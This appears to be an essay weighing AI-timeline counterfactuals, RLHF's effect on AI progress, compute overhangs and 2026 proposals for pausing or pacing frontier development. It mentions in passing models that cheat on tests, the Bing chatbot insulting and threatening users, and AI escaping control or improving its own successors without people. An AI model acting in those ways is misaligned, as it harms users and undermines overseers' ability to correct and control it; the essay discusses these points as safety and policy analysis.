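For the scaling law itself, m was high. Hestness's group published in December 2017, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT in September 2019, and Kaplan's group at OpenAI in January 2020. Three teams published within just over two years, which is strong evidence that someone would have found the law. But finding it took a few hundred small training runs, while acting on it by training GPT-3 took millions of dollars and an employer willing to spend them. Far fewer people could do that, so m was smaller for GPT-3.

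The record of doubles doesn't clearly support either side on dates. In about a fifth of Merton's cases the discoveries fell within a single year, but in about a third they were spread over ten years or more. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day in 1876. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until three people rediscovered them in 1900. Mendel's case is more interesting for Manheim because the idea was in print throughout and nobody was looking for it.

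KDnuggets' *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016) summarises Alexander Wissner-Gross's review of well-known AI advances over 30 years, which suggests that their timing may depend more on datasets than on algorithms. The advances came about 18 years after someone proposed the main algorithm, but less than three years after the main dataset became available. Image recognition, for example, used a kind of network from 1989 and a labelled collection from 2010. The review covers only a handful of hand-picked cases and leaves out computing power, which also grew in those years. If the review is roughly right, though, individual visionaries matter less to the date than shared resources such as the web, which every large company had.

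### Solar panels, reactors and rules of grammar

Manheim replies to the commenter that people treat technology as predetermined. He asks whether Microsoft and Facebook, with their own goals and incentives, would have focused on language models, though he does not claim that language research would have stopped. He also points to technologies that were accessible but lacked excitement and market pressure. He says solar power "was abandoned for a couple decades in the 1970s and 1980s", as was nuclear power.

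Neither example fits those dates. The price of solar panels fell roughly tenfold between 1976 and 1990. The US government cut its solar research budget sharply in the 1980s, but Japanese firms were putting solar cells in pocket calculators, and other buyers wanted them for lighthouses and remote radio stations. Nuclear power boomed in the same decades, when France built most of its reactors, and world nuclear output rose about 25-fold from 1970 to 1990. The long stall came afterwards in most countries, because of cost, accidents and public opposition rather than a lack of interest.

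The recoveries are a bigger problem for him. After Germany began to pay generously for solar power in 2000, world capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt to 40 in ten years, or some 45% a year. That is fast, but it is steady growth over a decade, far short of a ten-thousandfold leap in one year. Nuclear power has not caught up at all. If AI in the quiet timeline behaved like either of them, it would arrive much later and without a sudden jump at the end, and Landau-Taylor would be right about the date.

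The history of language research is a closer comparison, and it supports Manheim more. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) describes a field that alternated between two approaches every couple of decades. In the 1950s it favoured empiricism, learning from the statistics of real text. By the 1970s it favoured rationalism, writing rules of grammar from theory, and in the 1990s it returned to statistics. So researchers left a workable approach alone for about twenty years. Church expected another swing towards rationalism in the 2010s, but instead neural networks took the field further than ever towards learning from data. One likely reason is that search, translation and advertising were by then earning money from statistical methods. Manheim's cloud companies earn money from language models from 2021 on, so they too would have a reason not to drop them.

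His best precedent for a steep recovery is neural networks for images. Most computer vision researchers had neglected them for years when AlexNet cut the error rate in the field's main contest from about 26% to 15% in 2012. AlexNet also used cheap hardware made for another market, but it needed only two gaming cards, which a graduate student could buy. The quiet firms would need most of a million data-centre chips.

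### What kind of companies, and who worries

Manheim's second claim does not depend on the date. He sees a "tremendous difference" between firms that began with safety in mind and firms that did not, and thinks his critic underrates how long founders shape a company. He thinks engineers describe the faults of language models as alignment problems only because people who took AGI seriously designed the models. Otherwise, engineers would treat a model that cheats as a source of errors to patch, and would add a few more tests.

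This seems right about vocabulary and institutions. The review *More Was Possible*, in Asterisk, calls Yudkowsky "inarguably the founder of the field" and says most people who work in it probably do so because of him in some way. It is hard to imagine cloud companies with no such staff letting outside evaluators test their unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do. But founders' intentions guarantee little. Musk helped start OpenAI because he feared Google's AI, and later built xAI's cluster faster than anyone had built one before.

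Manheim argues that somebody was bound to notice scaling, and by the same reasoning somebody would have noticed the danger too. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might take control, Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. All three wrote before Yudkowsky was born, so they are not subject to the objection, raised by a commenter on the essay, that nobody can count the people who might have discovered the risk alone because most of them had already read Yudkowsky.

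Their warnings did not produce a research field, which took another forty years and somebody who worked on little else. A realistic quiet world would have a few worried professors and no organisation for them to join, so it would be less prepared than ours but not as unaware of the risk as Manheim suggests.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the safety movement's most widely used invention, allows a more exact test. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, in which they used about 900 human comparisons to train a simulated figure to do a backflip.

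Christiano wanted to prepare for systems whose work people cannot easily judge, and thought researchers first had to get the simple version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), working. His critics say he made AI more profitable. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that training on good examples would have done nearly as well commercially, and that the more valuable human feedback became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. He added that safety researchers were a small share of the people in AI and were not trying to speed it up.

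He later guessed in a footnote that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 placed him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but outside the top ten. He estimated that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He thought human feedback was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He asked why, if others were bound to use human feedback, no other laboratory had done so in the year and a half between the two, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The gap was two and a half years, which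 helps his case. DeepMind published a chatbot trained this way, Sparrow, in September 2022, but one of its senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had led the human-feedback work on language models at OpenAI, so Sparrow is poor evidence of independent discovery.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when the public had no idea how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably with GPT-4. In comparisons he had seen, an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated answers was only modestly worse than one trained with full reinforcement learning. He also expected John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this "or something else equally good". Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held back if Christiano had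 argued for it.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in February 2023. Habryka, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, called the result economically unviable. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without human feedback did not. Neither knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a chatbot needs human feedback to be economically viable.

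Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they talked about dates. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that and estimated that it would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment. He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his estimate for the method alone would be at least four to eight weeks. Even that is far less than the years at stake in the founding of OpenAI. Christiano said the better argument against safety-minded people was that they had helped train large language models in the first place.

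Another commenter argued that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it sped up AI. The reply was that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. That is correct, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Habryka remembered colleagues telling him both that nobody else would do this work for safety's sake and that somebody would soon do it for profit. Both claims can be true if the profit motive arrives later, as Christiano says it did. In that case, the benefit lies in whatever safety researchers did with their head start.

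### Date, readiness and steepness

Researchers did less with the head start than Christiano had hoped. He had expected the next methods, such as having two models debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small models. He underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100, so part of the head start passed before anyone had a model good enough for these methods. He conceded that researchers could have worked on something else while others developed human feedback.

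An example with invented numbers shows how changing the date trades off against readiness. Suppose 200 people work on AI safety before the public starts paying attention to AI, and 2,000 afterwards. An invention that brings forward public attention and everything after it by one week removes 200 person-weeks of safety work, because the lost week comes out of the quiet period. If the same invention lets ten people start useful research two years early, it adds about 1,000 person-weeks, so there is a net gain if the speed-up is less than five weeks. Most of Christiano's estimates for ChatGPT fall below that threshold, and none of Habryka's do. If the invention instead brought AGI closer without drawing public attention sooner, each week of speed-up would remove 2,000 person-weeks, and half a week would cancel the gain.

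The founding of OpenAI moved the date much more, perhaps by years. It also did more for readiness, by giving the public a product to react to and safety researchers large models to study. Whether the world gained on balance depends on how much of the safety work needed those models. Christiano thinks most of it did.

It is harder to credit anyone with changing how steeply AI capability rose. If companies that started later could have progressed no faster than the real ones did, OpenAI's founders made the whole rise happen earlier but left its speed about the same. Training with human feedback may have made the rise slightly more gradual, the opposite of what its critics fear. Christiano argued that without it, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then changed their views and spending more abruptly.

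## Whether holding back stores up a later jump

In Manheim's story, companies slow AI down unintentionally by overlooking scaling, and most of the progress they missed arrives within about a year. Opponents of a deliberate slowdown fear a similar jump. If large training runs stop while researchers keep finding better methods and factories keep making better chips, AI capability could rise suddenly once the restriction is lifted. In 2023 OpenAI gave this risk as a reason to start early.

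### The case for starting early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI releases increasingly powerful models instead of waiting because a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. He added that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning slow progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. One reason was that an early AGI would leave less of a compute overhang.

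Some readers found this puzzling because companies in 2023 could still have made their training runs many times larger, so an AGI built that year would have had plenty of unused hardware to expand into. The claim makes more sense as a warning about stopping. Companies could work on AGI for ten years, or stop for ten years and then resume. AGI is about ten years away in both cases, but companies that keep working use better chips as they arrive, while companies that stop gain a decade of chip improvements all at once when they resume, so only stopping stores up a jump.

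The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* separates three claims that the case for an early start depends on: a slow takeoff is safer, an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, and time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. Even if the first two are true, an early start could be a mistake if the years given up were worth more than the smoother takeoff.

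Christiano put numbers on this trade in a 2023 post about whether evaluators should publish what they learn about models' abilities. He was thinking mainly of agents. Companies were spending billions on larger models, and if they spent only millions on agents, the neglected field would be like dry tinder. Improving agents early would speed AI up, but it would also use up easy gains that a later rush of investment would otherwise find. He guessed that each day of speed-up would give back half a day later, and considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much, and often much more, once AI systems are very powerful. Together these guesses give:

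net gain = (days given back × value of a later day) − 1 = (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0

If 0.9 days are given back, the gain is equivalent to 0.8 of a present day, and if none are, the loss is a full day. Christiano leaned towards a small benefit but strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents for the sake of safety. He was much more confident about publishing information, whose benefits he estimated at five to ten times the harm from the extra speed.

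### OpenAI's own chips

How much of a day gained now is lost to slower progress later depends on the kind of progress. Christiano pointed out that if everything sped up by one day, AGI would come exactly one day sooner, so the average loss has to be zero. He put the loss above zero for software and well below zero for the quantity and quality of chips, where a day gained now leads to further speed-ups later.

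This makes OpenAI's later conduct hard to reconcile with its essay. About a year after the essay came out, Altman was trying to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and in 2025 the company arranged computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion. Buying existing chips does fit the early-start argument. If a company trains on them at once, fewer are left unused. Its next step then has to wait until TSMC makes more chips, and the step after that has to wait until someone builds new factories. Those waits would keep later progress slow, but paying for more factories and data centres shortens them. The spending also provides more hardware for running copies of an AGI once somebody has trained one.

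OpenAI could answer that rivals would have bought the chips anyway. That may be a good reason to compete, but it has nothing to do with preventing an overhang. The essay itself suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

### When a restriction stores up progress

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a cap on training compute speeds up later progress only if the cap ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if they can then catch up to where they would have been. If they instead resume at the old rate, a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thinks the truth is somewhere between full catch-up and none, but does not know where.

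He asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of its size in 2018. The earlier estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that methods became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, or 1.5 times if only the gains seen in small models count. Over five years that is a factor of 98 or 7.6, so the 2018 run would have been equivalent to a 2023 run between a hundredth and an eighth of GPT-4's size. Chips alone would not have let anyone catch up, so a company that stops training but keeps its researchers at work can recover much more than one that also stops research.

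A company that pauses also gains less experience with large training runs. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the company did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A paused company goes without the revenue, new researchers, useful data and research help that stronger models bring. But stronger models can also slow progress, since a frightening new ability may persuade people to hold back.

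Each year of a pause today would still add more to a later jump than a year of neglect in Manheim's scenario. Customers would keep paying to use existing models, so chipmakers would still have a reason to improve the memory, packaging and links that the quiet world lacked. AI companies would also keep engineers who have trained large models.

The size of a later jump depends as much on how a cap ends as on what builds up under it. A cap can expire on a fixed date, a court can strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress can repeal it. Stein-Perlman recommends raising the cap gradually or replacing it with safety tests that each training run must pass. He also notes that some ways of slowing AI avoid the jump, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas.

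A company that is ahead can pause without permanently losing its lead if it can return quickly to its old path afterward. If it can only resume at its old rate, the pause creates no overhang but uses up the lead. The pauses that do the least harm to a leading company are therefore also the most likely to end in a jump.

### Two paths to the same model

Stein-Perlman mainly asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of no progress followed by an instant jump to the same level. As a hypothetical example with a slower jump, suppose AI becomes dangerous at four orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's best models. Effective compute could grow by one order of magnitude a year, or everyone could halt for three years, after which it would grow by three orders of magnitude a year.

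| | Steady path | Halt, then jump |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the dangerous level | 4 years | 4 years 4 months |
| Time with nothing better than today's models | None | 3 years |
| Time with increasingly strong models | 4 years | 1 year 4 months |
| Time spent on the last order of magnitude | 1 year | 4 months |

The halt postpones the dangerous level by only four months, and it gives safety researchers 32 fewer months to work with models stronger than today's. If a month of safety work with today's models counts as 1 and a month with stronger models counts as v, the steady path is worth 48v and the halt is worth 36 + 16v. The steady path is therefore better if v is greater than 1.125, meaning that stronger models make safety work more than an eighth more valuable.

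This result depends on the speed of growth after the halt. At two orders of magnitude a year, the path with the halt takes five years, and steady progress is better only if v is greater than 1.5. At the old rate of one a year, it takes seven years, and the halt is better whatever v is. The steady path might also speed up by itself. If AI took over much of AI research and the last order of magnitude took four months on that path too, the steady path would last only 40 months, and v would again have to be greater than 1.5, even when compared with the faster jump. Christiano's guess of about 2 for v would still favour steady progress in all these cases except the one where growth returns to its old rate.

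The steady path is therefore safer if researchers learn a lot from stronger models and if companies and governments act on what they learn. Christiano's experience with debate supports the first condition, because the work needed much larger models and waiting with small ones would not have supplied them. The halt is safer if the most urgent work can be done with today's models. Protecting models from theft, training auditors and negotiating with China all take time, and none obviously needs a stronger model. The halt is also safer if it leads to a lasting agreement, so that the fast phase never comes.

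### What limits on loss would store up

By late 2026 the leading companies were proposing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, an approach known as pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it, from a pause, in which developers halt and later resume, possibly in a worse position. Thompson adds that even if the companies are sincere, pacing would also suit them commercially by giving them time to get customers using what the models can already do.

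In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves something unused. Limits on loss create an algorithmic overhang, moving chips from research to other work creates a compute overhang, and delaying the use of finished models creates a capability overhang. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Whether it does depends on how much each proposal stores up and how easily a company could release it.

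*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki suggesting limits on loss that companies would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He gives no figure for the first limit. If loss keeps falling at its rate since February, OpenAI would need only about two and a half months to get from its unreleased November model to a loss of 0.70, where he expects new abilities to begin.

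Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods under such a limit. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a one-year limit would store up to 0.8 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, minus any from post-training, which companies could still use. The stored gains would grow for as long as the limit lasted. A company that broke the limit, or someone who stole the methods, could apply them all in one run. In a comment under Manheim's post, Stein-Perlman predicts that pacing would probably end suddenly if China stole the accumulated methods. Pachocki envisages a series of limits, which would release the gains in steps if companies complied.

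A cap on loss would also be a weak brake on progress. Ivanov concludes from his study of open-weight models that it could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, because models with the same loss keep getting better. He estimates that 35% to 75% of the speed would remain, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal as a standard that others could build on, but would like it much more if it also limited research into pretraining methods.

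Manheim goes further, and thinks that limits on pretraining alone are fundamentally insufficient and that all training should first stop until there are agreed rules. This fits his story, in which the quiet world has no rules when its delay ends because nobody used the delay to prepare. People who chose to stop training would at least know from the start why they were stopping.

### Moving chips and making models wait

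A limit on research compute slows the discovery of methods as well as their use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, have an auditor check the log, and publish how much of their compute goes to improving AI. In their example, a company that uses 66% of its compute to improve AI and 19% to serve customers raises the customer share to 51% and also gives more to safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, by a year.

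Going from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capability work 4.4-fold. By Greenblatt's formula, with research labour unchanged, that would roughly halve the speed of software progress. Progress could slow further, because companies' internal AI agents also run on the capped compute. Reversing the cut would multiply that compute by 4.4, an overhang of 0.6 orders of magnitude. Unlike the store of methods under a limit on loss, this factor stays the same however long the cap lasts, because the cap is a share of total compute. Companies would also have to take the chips back from paying customers, which would discourage a sudden reversal.

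The weak point is separating capability work from other work, because many experiments serve both purposes. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede, in the version on their own website, that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about six percentage points, but that would still be large against a cap of 15%.

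In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes a speed limit to keep AI from building its own successors without people. A significantly more capable model could not be used to help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long such waiting periods would delay the automation of AI research and of nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

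| Wait before a new model may do AI research | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all office work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both use models from the AI Futures Project. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock attribute the short delays to research continuing with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026),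 he says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

However, the waiting period stores up little capability. If Anthropic's capability scores rise by 29 points a year, as METR's trend line suggests, holding a model back for 60 days creates an overhang of about five points. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a similar rule that lets training continue during the wait, partly because delaying training would create an algorithmic overhang.

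Lifland's figures suggest this is a good reason. He estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company would recover more than 90% of the delay. It would recover none of a 14-day wait, because that wait would also slow research. If these models are right, pausing only training would lead to nearly the full catch-up that critics of slowing down fear, while slowing research would largely avoid it.

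### Pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a different recommendation by asking what launch date would be best for people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, better medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to an average of 1,400 years. On those figures, launching immediately lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

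Waiting can lower that chance, but people die in the meantime. In his simplest model of timing, the best wait in years is:

t = (1 / r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If p is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, 3.9 years when it cuts the risk by 50% a year, and 1.7 years at 90% a year. At 1% a year, the formula gives an immediate launch as the best choice, despite the 50% risk, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

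Few people would accept that last result, which follows largely from Bostrom leaving future generations out of his calculation. Including them makes extinction a far greater loss and the loss from delay relatively small, which can make much longer waits worthwhile. Bostrom leaves that view for future work.

Bostrom's more elaborate model is more useful here because it lets the value of waiting change over time. Safety researchers have to study weaker systems until AGI exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait between a few months and a few years before full deployment.

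A late pause can also delay the dangerous level for longer. Suppose the three-year halt comes after the third order of magnitude instead of at the start, again followed by growth of three orders a year. The dangerous level then arrives after six years and four months, two years later than with an early halt. Only one order of magnitude remains after the halt, so the faster growth makes up little of the lost time. Researchers also spend the halt with models that have a thousand times the effective compute of today's. If the danger lay several orders further on, though, the later jump would make up more of the delay.

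Bostrom's models do not include this kind of catch-up, but he lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, he writes, the progress that follows could be explosive and riskier than steady progress. In an extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous models, and then nobody could control them. His own plan also creates an overhang, because it leaves a finished AGI waiting. Someone could release it by deploying or stealing it, without new chips or another training run.

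A late pause is also the hardest to keep up, because rivals are close to the same goal. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead for extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about leads between countries. He argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. By Greenblatt's formula, nine times the compute with equal labour makes research about 2.7 times as fast, and if AI also supplied all the labour, research could be close to nine times as fast.

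Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The two views are compatible for short pauses. With nine times the compute, the United States could probably regain a few months' lead, but that compute advantage would not stop China from finishing its own AGI during an American pause of several years.
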